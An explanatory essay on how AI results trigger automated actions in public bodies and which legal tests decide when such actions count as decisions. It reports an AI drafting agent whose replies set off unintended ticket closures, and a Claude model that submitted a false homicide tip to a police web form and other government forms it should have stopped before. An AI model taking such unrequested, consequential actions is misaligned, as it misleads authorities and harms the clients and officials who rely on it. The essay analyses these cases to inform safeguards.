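# Human approval, validation and audit trails for actions triggered by AI in public bodies

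## How an AI result sets off an action

Public bodies increasingly use software in which one system's result automatically starts the next step. For example, a tax return arrives, one program checks it, and another sends the refund. Most of these programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote. But some results now come from AI systems that read documents, score applications or sort incoming messages, and their mistakes are harder to foresee. An AI result can then stop a payment or close a case file without any official having looked at the case. People usually propose human approval, validation and audit trails as safeguards, but they disagree considerably about which actions need which of them.

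In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system reads 10,000 documents a day, such as payslips, bank statements, tenancy agreements and letters from employers. Most trigger no action. When a payslip shows an income above the limit, the AI system sends a "no longer eligible" message with the claimant's case number to the payment and letter systems. The payment system then suspends next month's benefit, and the letter system prints a notice. All of this happens within a few seconds, without a caseworker opening the file.

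Suppose that 300 documents a day lead to such a message and that the AI system is right about 285 of them. The other 15 are false positives, cases that it flags wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is then 95 per cent. At that precision, 15 households a day lose a payment, for example because the system mistook a one-off bonus for a regular wage.

### Events, commands and triggers

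Engineers call this kind of design event-driven. An event is a message that one system sends when something has happened. The system that sends it, in this case the AI document reader, is the producer. A piece of software called a broker passes the event on to the subscribers, which are the systems or people that receive it and may act on it. As with a mailing list, the producer sends the message once and every subscriber gets a copy.

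A command, unlike an event, tells a service to do something, and typically only one service should receive it, according to *Messages, events, and commands*, documentation from the messaging software company Particular. In *CloudEvents*, a set of conference slides, Davis, Vasters and colleagues made a similar distinction. They wrote that "Events carry facts" and go out as information for anyone interested, which may be nobody, while the sender of the other kind of message expects something to happen.

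The difference between a command and an event matters for working out who is responsible. If an official sends the payment system the command "suspend payment 4711", somebody wanted that payment to stop, and it should be possible to find out who. The event "no longer eligible" doesn't show that anyone wanted the payment stopped, because the AI system would send the same message even if no payment system received it.

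An AI result sets off an action through a trigger, a configured rule that starts the action when a given event occurs. In the benefits agency, the rule might suspend the next payment whenever "no longer eligible" comes in, which in effect turns a statement into an order. Whoever wrote the rule, perhaps two years ago in a project meeting, decided what would happen after every future message of that type, so nobody decides the individual case of the claimant whose payslip came in this morning. Often the trigger starts a whole workflow, a fixed sequence of steps that software carries out. The agency's workflow could suspend the payment, print the letter, wait 30 days for a reply and then close the file.

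When an AI system produces the event, the name "no longer eligible" presents a model's conclusion from a payslip as a fact, and it is false 15 times a day. The name "analysis completed, result: income above limit" would be true even if the model had misread the payslip. The payment system cannot distinguish a fact from a model's conclusion, since it receives only the event's name and the data sent with it. A seemingly technical choice of wording can therefore hide that the event reports a prediction.

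### What a standard for event messages leaves open

The Netherlands has a government standard for such messages. *NL GOV profile for CloudEvents 1.1*, by Gerrits, Jansen and Bijpost, adapts CloudEvents, an international specification for describing events in a common format, for the Dutch government. Forum Standaardisatie, which advises on open standards for the Dutch public sector, gives an example of its intended use in *Intakeadvies NL GOV profile for CloudEvents* (2024): a municipality knows at once when a resident moves house. The Forum's *Forumadvies NLGov profile for CloudEvents* (2025) proposes that the standard cover notifications about changes in all registers. Under its *Versiewijziging NL GOV CloudEvents naar versie 1.1 uitstekend beheer* (2026), the new version stays mandatory on a "comply or explain" basis, so an organisation must use it or give its reasons for not doing so.

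An AI system's result can be sent in the same kind of message as a change of address, so the profile applies here even though it is not about AI.

Gerrits and colleagues define an event as a data record of an occurrence, and an occurrence as the capture of "a statement of fact" while software is running. The event does not include a destination, and routing software determines who should receive it. The profile contains no requirements for how a subscriber should interpret or process what it receives, but Gerrits and colleagues note that the parties often need business-level agreements as well. Those agreements, if they exist, therefore determine whether "no longer eligible" leads to a line in a monthly chart or to an unpaid rent bill.

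Several subscribers can receive the same event, each with its own trigger. In the benefits agency, these might be the payment system, the letter system, the fraud team and the statistics unit. One false positive then sets off several actions at once. If a caseworker must approve only the payment suspension, the letter system can still print a notice and the fraud team's software can still flag the claimant.

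Subscribers can also join later. CDEvents, a project that defines a shared vocabulary of events for software tools, cites the CloudEvents design goals that developers can build producers and consumers independently, and that a producer can send events before any consumer is listening. This is much of the appeal for engineers, but in a public body it can mean that an AI system's results are used for purposes the system was never tested for. Suppose the benefits agency tested its document reader when only the statistics unit received the results, and found that an error in one case out of 20 did no harm to a monthly chart. A year later the payments department subscribes, perhaps without the knowledge of the team that built the reader. Nobody has changed or retested the AI system, but its errors now leave people without money for rent.

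A subscriber may learn little from the message itself. Under the Dutch profile, a valid message needs only four attributes: an identifier, a source, the version of the specification and the type of event. The subject and time of the event are optional. None of the four required attributes records whether a person or a model arrived at the result, although a producer can add attributes of its own. The profile's sample message, which announces a change in the status of a case, includes a field called "gecontroleerd" ("checked") with the value "ja", but there is no explanation of who checked what. If a payment system received a real message with such a field, it could not determine from the field alone whether a caseworker had compared the payslip with the claim or a program had confirmed that the case number had the right number of digits.

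When a network fails, a producer that is unsure whether a message got through may send it again. The profile requires the combination of source and identifier to be unique for each distinct event, so a subscriber may, but does not have to, treat two messages with the same combination as one. This does not catch every duplicate, because a producer is allowed but not required to reuse the identifier when it resends a message, and a single occurrence can lead to more than one event. Duplicates hardly matter for some actions, such as suspending a payment that is already suspended, but recovering an overpayment of 200 euros twice takes 400 euros from someone who owed 200. Whoever attaches a trigger to an event therefore has to know whether repeating the action would cause harm.

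Late messages cause a different problem. Suppose the AI system sends a message on Monday that a claimant is no longer eligible, and on Tuesday a caseworker spots the mistake and corrects the file, which produces a new event, "eligible". If Monday's message is delayed until Wednesday, the payment stops even though the file has already been corrected. The Dutch profile addresses this with sequence numbers, so a message numbered 1234 that arrives after number 1235 is out of date. The sample message also links to further information about the person, which a payment system could check before stopping a payment. The profile leaves it to the subscriber's developers to build in either check.

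Finally, an action can produce a new event. Gerrits and colleagues include this in their definition of a consumer, whose logic "might lead to the occurrence of new events". Once the payment system has suspended the benefit, it publishes the event "payment suspended". A municipal housing office subscribes to that event and stops a rent subsidy that depends on the benefit. Its software then publishes "subsidy stopped", and so on. I think such chains are hard to govern because only the first message is wrong.

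The payment and the subsidy have both stopped. The housing office receives a true statement from a trustworthy source, but nothing in it shows that the payment stopped because of a misread payslip. Correcting the first message does not restore the subsidy unless somebody has also built triggers for corrections.

### A drafting agent that closed tickets

The benefits agency's AI system only reads and reports. An AI agent also chooses and takes actions through other software, and any of those actions can set off a trigger that its owners had forgotten about. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which gives federal departments practical direction on such systems, includes a case study of this. The case study names no department or date, so it is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not as evidence of how often this happens.

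In the case study, an AI service agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases to the right team. Its designers meant it only to draft. During a surge in requests, tickets begin to close after the agent drafts its replies, because the ticketing system automatically marks a ticket as resolved after certain reply and routing actions unless someone has explicitly prevented it. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

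An earlier administrator had presumably set the ticketing system to close a ticket after a reply, assuming that the reply came from an employee who had dealt with the problem. That assumption is reasonable when people write the replies, but once software writes them, the same rule closes cases that no one has dealt with. Nobody decided to close these tickets, and the agent need not have been trying to close them.

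The guide then retells the story with safeguards in place. The agent runs in a "draft only" mode with a short list of allowed actions, and it cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts something that resembles closing a ticket, or sets off a closure workflow, it pauses automatically and the team gets an alert. Employees have a stop button and a tested procedure for reopening tickets. When the surge comes, the team notices the problem immediately, finds every action in a log and reopens the affected cases.

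In the version with the better outcome, the agent still causes tickets to close even though it cannot change their status. The most likely explanation is that the restrictions applied to the agent, while the rule that closed the tickets was part of the ticketing system. If so, the pause and the reopening procedure produced the better outcome, and the restrictions alone would have failed. The Government of Canada also advises departments to map the process in detail before they start, and a map that included the ticketing system's rules might have prevented the closures.

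### A false tip from outside

An agency can inspect its own triggers, but it has much less control over AI systems that other organisations run and whose output arrives through its public forms. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form.

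ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic's account, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

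The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and the company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Fortune also mentions that an Anthropic model submitted forms to another, unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

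The tip led to no action in the homicide case. A similar tip could do so if a police force attaches a trigger to the event "tip received", so that each new tip creates a task for the detective on the case or sends a patrol to the street that the tip mentions. The force cannot make the AI system that wrote the tip wait for approval, because it did not build or buy that system. It can only control what its own software does with the tips it receives. In the homicide case, the records helped the police find the submission once they knew about it, but for more than two months nothing had alerted them that a machine had written it.

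### People in the loop and on the loop

The usual safeguard is to put a person somewhere in the chain, and there are two common ways to do this. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. In the benefits agency, a caseworker would have to approve each of the day's 300 proposed suspensions before the payment stopped. With a human on the loop, a person watches the running system and can intervene. A supervisor would see on a screen that the system had suspended 300 payments since the morning and could switch off the trigger if the number suddenly rose to 900, though some payments would already have stopped by then.

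An example of levels of autonomy in the Canadian guide also illustrates the difference. At one level, software proposes a meeting time and drafts an invitation for a person to approve, which keeps that person in the loop. At the next, it schedules the meeting, logs what it has done and notifies the user. This comes close to having a person on the loop, provided that the user reads the notification and can still cancel. The choice matters little for a meeting, but for actions that alter a system's state, such as sending, spending or updating a record, the guide generally calls for a confirmation step.

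"Human in the loop" can cover two kinds of review. The Government of Canada defines it as a person reviewing and approving, or correcting, "outputs or proposed actions" at defined points. A caseworker who compares the payslip with the AI system's reading of it is checking an output. If the caseworker decides whether the agency should stop the payment, they are reviewing a proposed action, and they might refuse it even if the reading was correct, for instance because the claimant has already reported the new job and agreed a date for the benefit to end.

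The safeguards therefore have separate names. Validation is a person's check that an AI result is correct. An approval gate is a point at which software holds an action until an authorised person releases it. An audit trail is a protected record from which someone can later reconstruct how an input led to an action, but it does not stop any action by itself. An agency can have any one of these without the others. For example, it could keep an accurate log of 15 wrongful suspensions a day without preventing them, or a manager could release suspensions in batches without checking any payslips.

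Human checks also take staff time. If a caseworker needs five minutes to validate one "no longer eligible" message, the day's 300 messages take 25 hours, or a full working day for about three people, to look for 15 errors. Whether that is too much depends on what happens to the 15 households in the meantime and on how many of the errors the caseworkers would catch.

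## When a triggered action counts as a decision

In many legal systems, a person can demand notice, reasons or a review by an official only when a public body has made a "decision" about them. When one step triggers the next, it is hard to say which step is the decision. In the benefits agency, a misread payslip stops the payment within seconds, and the workflow closes the file 30 days later. If only closing the file counts as a decision, the household may go a month without the payment before it can ask for a review. If reading the payslip already counts, the agency owes notice, reasons or a review for a step that nobody outside the agency can see and that usually has no consequences.

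*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The agency's process contains a prediction (the income is above the limit) and an execution (the payment stops), but it is hard to identify a decision about this particular household between them. Lawmakers and courts still have to determine which step counts as the decision, and they have chosen different steps.

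### Article 22, element by element

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the company involved.

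The court read the "right" as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. An agency therefore cannot introduce automatic suspensions and rely on people to object.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An agency that calls its suspensions a "technical hold" would therefore probably not prevent them from counting as decisions.

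"Solely" is the easiest element for a public body to change, because it can add a person. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a token human step does not take a decision outside the rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. If a caseworker releases all 300 of the day's suspensions with one click, the agency still decides solely by automated means.

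Under the same guidelines, denying someone a social benefit that the law grants, such as child or housing benefit, counts as a legal effect. The statistics unit's monthly chart has no comparable effect on anyone.

A decision that meets all these conditions is lawful only under one of three exceptions: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency will normally need a law, because a claimant who depends on the money is hardly free to refuse consent. That law must contain suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union, relying on recital 71, held that these must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, although Article 22 itself lists these minimum safeguards only for contract and consent.

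Article 22 also restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. The benefits agency may encounter such data in payslips, which can show deductions for union dues or, in Germany, church tax. An AI system that reads the whole payslip processes those deductions along with the wage, and it may be difficult to establish whether its conclusion is "based on" them.

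Finally, if an action counts as a decision, the person affected has a right to be informed. They can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. The SCHUFA dispute was about this right.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. It predicts that each person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

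SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

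The Court of Justice of the European Union found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. On the score's effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. Because the score played a "determining role", the court held that producing it was itself a decision, at least where a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it.

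The court also considered what would follow if the score were only a preparatory act. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would not have decided anything. The bank would owe one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Splitting the work between the two companies would therefore have left OQ unable to obtain an explanation.

SCHUFA's scoring therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on credit scores was sufficient, partly because it regulated only the use of a score and not its production. The same doubt could arise for a public body, because a statute that permits an agency to suspend payments does not necessarily permit it to use software to establish the facts that justify the suspension.

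Lawyers found the first of these steps surprising. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, noted that a refusal of credit plainly falls under Article 22 and that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, but that it is less clear whether a score can be a decision. The answer depended heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, so a court that heard different evidence about lenders might have reached a different result. The judgment also sets no percentage threshold for "strongly".

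### One event, several legal positions

The benefits agency's original design comes under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no caseworker is involved and a household loses a payment it is legally entitled to. The suspension is itself a decision, and the agency is responsible for both the reading and the suspension.

SCHUFA matters more once the agency adds a caseworker who must release each suspension. Of the 300 suspensions, a perfect reviewer would release the 285 correct ones and stop the 15 errors, following the AI system in 95 per cent of cases. A careless reviewer who stopped only three would follow it in 99 per cent. Because both figures are high, the rate of agreement alone does not show whether the review is real or a formality. A court would have to look at what information the caseworkers had and whether they could have reached a different result.

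The more accurate an AI system is, the more a sensible official will rely on it, and the more its output will resemble a decision under SCHUFA. It is uncertain whether the court would treat output that officials check as a decision, since SCHUFA did not involve a lender whose staff checked each score. But a public body should not assume that an official's signature prevents the output from counting as one.

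The ruling applies most directly when different organisations carry out the steps. For example, if a tenant asks the municipal housing office why it stopped the rent subsidy, the office can say only that the benefit stopped. The explanation is in the payslip and the AI system's reading of it, and the benefits agency has both. OQ's bank was in a similar position.

The same event can also have a different legal character for each subscriber, so under SCHUFA the producer's duties may depend on what its subscribers do. A team whose document reader at first served only the statistics unit could be producing decisions once the payments department subscribed. The practical solution is probably a contractual or organisational rule that nobody may attach a trigger that affects individuals without telling the producer.

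### Canada, Germany and France

Canada's federal government uses a much wider test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of human decision-makers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file, even if the officer makes the final decision. The system does not have to be AI, because fixed rules can also replace judgment.

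The decision the system supports must be administrative, meaning it can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The guide excludes calculations and straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes clerical steps, such as checking that a form has no empty fields.

At the benefits agency, the AI system's work falls on both sides of this line. Comparing an income figure with a statutory limit resembles the age check. Working out whether a payment on a payslip is a regular wage or a one-off bonus requires judgment, so the system would be in scope. The example's false positives come from this second task.

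The Government of Canada also requires a department that starts using an existing system for a related or different service to treat this as a significant modification and update its impact assessment. A payments department that subscribed to a reader built for statistics would presumably have to do this. However, the directive is only an internal policy for about 97 federal institutions, it does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, and its duties increase with a system's expected impact. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

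Germany has a narrower rule. Section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers only administrative acts issued entirely by software. It permits them if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means that the authority may choose between lawful outcomes, for instance when a statute says that it "may" withdraw a permit. A margin of assessment means that it has some freedom in applying a vague term, such as "suitable". The rule is based on the idea that an official should make any choice the law leaves open.

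The German test is clear for an age limit but less clear for AI. Deciding whether a claimant's income exceeds a threshold involves no discretion in the legal sense, but an AI system can still get it wrong, so a rule that bars software from making choices does not protect people from software that misreads facts. Social benefits have their own provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must take account of relevant facts that the person reports and that the automated procedure would miss. This would help a claimant who had explained the bonus in a letter, but only if an official or a system read the letter.

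In both German provisions, the restriction no longer applies once an official takes part in issuing the act. A caseworker's involvement can therefore take a case outside section 35a, although it makes no difference to whether the Canadian directive applies.

French law also restricts the kind of algorithm that can be the sole basis for a decision. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that let authorities base individual administrative decisions solely on an algorithm, under certain conditions. The Council upheld this provision but added that the authority must remain in control of the algorithm and be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

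The ruling does not ban all machine learning. If the benefits agency trained its document reader once and approved each new version before use, the reader would not change its own rules while running. A system that adjusted itself overnight after every batch of payslips would be much harder to defend. But even an unchanging model could fail the other requirement if nobody at the agency could explain why it mistook this bonus for a wage.

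### Rules in motion: Britain, the EU and Australia

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law in June 2025, and its provisions on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. One factor in judging whether involvement is meaningful is how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

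The larger change is that the Act drops the general prohibition. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they inform the person affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data. A British benefits agency that wants to suspend payments automatically must therefore mainly ensure that it can offer a real review afterwards, though it still needs a lawful basis for processing the data. The 15 households would have a right to human intervention, but they might get it only after the rent was due.

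The European Commission proposed a milder change on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that the law should make clear that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

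EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That could weaken the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court read the existing wording as a prohibition. The proposal would probably affect public bodies less than companies, since a benefits agency would still need a law authorising its automated decisions. The clarification about contracts would hardly concern such an agency.

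It is also uncertain whether the change will survive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise omitted the change to Article 22. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the main GDPR amendments in that position without mentioning Article 22, but an omission from a news summary is only weak evidence that the change was dropped. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. In December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions in its largest group, the EPP. Article 22 and SCHUFA therefore apply unchanged for now.

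A more basic question in Australia has been whether an action can be a decision without a human mind behind it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a letter that seemed to release him from interest charges if he paid a lump sum. A tax official had produced the letter with a template. Most of the judges on the federal appeal court held that it contained no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge thought that the legal meaning of a decision had to keep up with how authorities work.

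The software in that case was a letter template, but the reasoning would also apply to AI. If a decision requires a mental process, a court has less to review as an agency automates more of an action. Some Australian statutes avoid this result. Social security law, for example, treats a computer program's decision as the decision of the head of the department.

A general law would replace such provisions with common rules. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions after investigating Robodebt. That scheme raised unlawful welfare debts using income averaging, not AI. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on it in late 2024. As of late 2026, the law still appears to be only planned.

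From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations under the federal Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. It covers programs that make a decision with significant effects on someone, and programs that do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision. This wording would include many preparatory steps, but agencies only have to describe their practice in general terms, so the household with the misread payslip would not receive an individual explanation under this duty.

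### A flag, a suspension and a patrol

Some triggered actions are hard to classify under any of these tests. Suppose the AI system's result only changes the order in which caseworkers open files. Nobody loses a payment, and a German court would be unlikely to see an administrative act, because the authority has not yet made a decision with legal effect on anyone outside it. But if a team handles 200 files a day and the software moves a new claim behind 3,000 others, the claimant waits another 15 working days. For someone with no other income, this could well be a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22.

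The Government of Canada's guide treats triage by complexity as in scope if a machine has defined the criteria, but excludes triage by age or province of residence under a legal rule. It also covers the use of biometric technology to select people for additional scrutiny. A flag that moves someone to the top of a fraud team's list may therefore count as a decision, even if an investigator later finds nothing. This seems right to the extent that the investigation itself burdens the claimant, for example by requiring two years of bank statements.

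A "temporary" suspension is easier to classify as a decision under the GDPR than under some national law, because recital 71 covers measures as well as final decisions. The household still has rent to pay this month, so the suspension affects it in the same way even if the agency says it will decide only after the claimant replies.

German unemployment insurance shows how national law and Article 22 can differ on what counts as a decision. Under section 331 of Book III of the Social Code, the employment agency can provisionally stop an ongoing payment without issuing a formal decision when it learns of facts that end the entitlement. It must tell the person and let them respond. If it has not revoked the entitlement within two months, it has to pay the arrears. The formal decision under national administrative law comes later, but if software made the stop without meaningful human involvement,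 the stop itself would probably already be a decision under Article 22. A public body that checks only its own country's procedural law could miss this.

The definitions are hardest to apply to the dispatch of police officers. Suppose an AI system monitors street microphones and sends the event "gunshot detected", and the dispatch system then sends the nearest patrol. The event contains a time and a place but no name. Article 22 protects an identifiable person who is the subject of a decision, and there may be no such person at the moment of dispatch. Police work on criminal offences generally falls under a separate EU directive, whose rule on automated decisions likewise concerns effects on an individual.

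Officers at the scene decide whom to stop or search, so a person makes the decision that clearly affects someone's rights. But the officers arrive expecting a gun. If the system mistook a firework for a gunshot, its error has put a teenager walking past at risk, and no test based on decisions about individuals describes the automatic dispatch well. Canada's guide counts launching an investigation into a person's conduct as a decision, but sending a patrol to a street corner is not yet such an investigation, and the directive does not bind municipal police. A police force that wants to control automatic dispatch needs a rule about the dispatch itself.

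### Narrow or wide

The case for a narrow definition is mainly practical. If every reading of a document counted as a decision requiring an individual notice, the benefits agency would send 10,000 notices a day, and 9,700 of them would tell people that nothing had happened. Claimants would soon stop reading them, including the ones that mattered. Officials also need to know in advance when the duties apply, and a test such as "draws strongly" gives the team building a system little guidance before anyone has used its results.

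Supporters of a wide definition point out that harm often occurs before the step lawyers recognise as the decision. By the time an official closes the file, the household may have missed a rent payment, and the official may see only that the claimant failed to reply. A narrow definition also gives agencies a reason to divide a process into stages and call the early ones preparation. The SCHUFA judgment is persuasive on this point because OQ actually lost protection. She could not find out how SCHUFA had calculated the score that led a lender to refuse her a loan.

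The workload objection is strongest against a definition that attaches every duty to every step. It is weaker against Canada's approach, which brings supporting systems into scope early, excludes clerical work and adjusts the duties to the impact. However, this approach requires departments to assess many systems that will never harm anyone, and someone has to judge where clerical work ends.

When one action triggers another, it seems most sensible to give people notice and a right to review at the first step that takes something from them, whatever the agency calls that step, and to require those responsible for earlier steps to supply the information needed to explain it. In the benefits agency, the decision would then be the suspension on the first day rather than the closing of the file on the thirtieth. The document reader's team would have to make the payslip and the system's reading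 of it available to the payments department and, where the law allows, to the housing office.

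## Checking a result is not the same as authorising an action

If stopping a benefit counts as a decision, the obvious safeguard is for a caseworker to check the AI system's result before the payment stops. Suppose she sees a monthly wage of 2,400 euros on the payslip, where the limit is 2,000, and clicks "confirmed". This is human validation, and it establishes that the AI system read the payslip correctly. She has not yet found out whether the agency may stop the payment or considered whether it should.

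A suspension therefore depends on three questions: whether the AI result is correct, whether the facts and the law permit the action, and whether the agency should take it in this case. The caseworker can check the AI's reading using the payslip alone. To know whether the law permits a suspension, the caseworker also needs to know whether the agency has to warn the claimant first and how large the household is, because a family with two children may have a higher limit. Whether to suspend is then a matter of judgement. If the claimant's job is a three-week contract that ends on Friday, for example, a suspension could leave her unable to pay the rent and save the agency very little.

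If the law orders the agency to suspend every payment above the limit, an official who has checked the facts has nothing left to decide, but if the law gives the agency discretion, someone must still decide whether to suspend the payment. A screen with a single "confirmed" button does not separate that decision from the check. The caseworker may mean only that the result is correct, but pressing the button stops the payment anyway.

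### Why most flags can be wrong

Even checking the document reader's output can take more work than an agency expects. Its 95 per cent precision depends on the claimants as well as on the model. Suppose the agency runs an AI system over all its 10,000 current cases, and 200 of the claimants are ineligible. The system catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. Staff would then have 474 flags to check, of which only 180, or 38 per cent, would be correct.

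| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ineligible | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Eligible | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Of the 474 flags, 180 are correct, so the precision is 38 per cent. Yet the system classified 9,686 of the 10,000 cases correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 97 per cent accurate. Precision is much lower than accuracy because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 3 per cent of eligible claimants produces more flags than catching 90 per cent of ineligible ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent of the claimants.

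In general, if p is the share of claimants who are ineligible, s the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of eligible claimants that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

With s and f unchanged, precision rises and falls with p. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants were ineligible, the system would flag 1,800 people correctly and 240 wrongly, a precision of 88 per cent. If only 50 were ineligible, it would flag 45 correctly and about 299 wrongly, a precision of 13 per cent. The same model can therefore be much less precise on a second run if the agency removes ineligible claimants after the first.

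Test results can mislead for the same reason. Developers often test a model on a sample with roughly equal numbers of eligible and ineligible claimants, because a random sample would contain few ineligible ones. On such a sample, this system would have a precision of 97 per cent. To reach even 95 per cent on the real 10,000 cases while still catching 180 ineligible claimants, it would have to cut the number of eligible claimants it wrongly flags from 294 to about 9.

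A caseworker who has heard that the system is 97 per cent accurate will probably expect nearly every flag to be right, but 294 of the 474 flags are wrong. If she nevertheless checks them all perfectly, she protects those 294 households from a wrongful suspension. Somebody still has to consider whether to stop payments to the other 180 households now.

### From "must" to "may" in Australia

In Australia, officials examined each case individually, but payments still stopped unlawfully because nobody considered whether they should stop. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the federal government penalises job seekers who fail to search for work, attend appointments or meet similar duties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, the agency Services Australia pays and cancels benefits, and outside employment service providers deal with most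 job seekers. The scheme's IT system follows fixed rules, so this is a case of rule-based automation, not AI.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates how Australia's federal agencies treat the public. Its *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how penalties for job seekers build up in stages. A job seeker who misses a duty without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves from the "Green Zone" to the "Warning Zone". After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check whether the duties are suitable, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of meeting the duties, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third leads to cancellation, and the person receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

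Until April 2022, the law stated that an official "must" impose the penalty once satisfied that someone had persistently failed to meet the duties and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". The bill's explanatory memorandum explained that officials should be able to refrain when a penalty would have no practical effect or was not the appropriate response, for example when a job seeker misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

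Under the old wording, the software could reasonably cancel a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, because the official had nothing more to decide. The new wording added a decision before cancellation, but the agencies did not change the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software constrained officials' use of their discretion and that officials did not consider using it.

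An audit that checked only for human involvement would have found it in every file. An official had looked into the failure, judged the excuse and established that the law permitted a cancellation, but nobody had made the further choice that Parliament had added, which was whether to cancel. An Australian rule attributes a program's decisions to the head of the department, but the Ombudsman still considered the cancellations contrary to law.

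The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. After DEWR paused these cancellations, another 45 people automatically lost payments under a separate provision, which it did not pause until late September. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), puts the number of cancellations at 985 for the same 964 people. Of these people, 24 per cent had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An official with a real choice would have had reason to weigh these circumstances. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

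### How two agencies missed it

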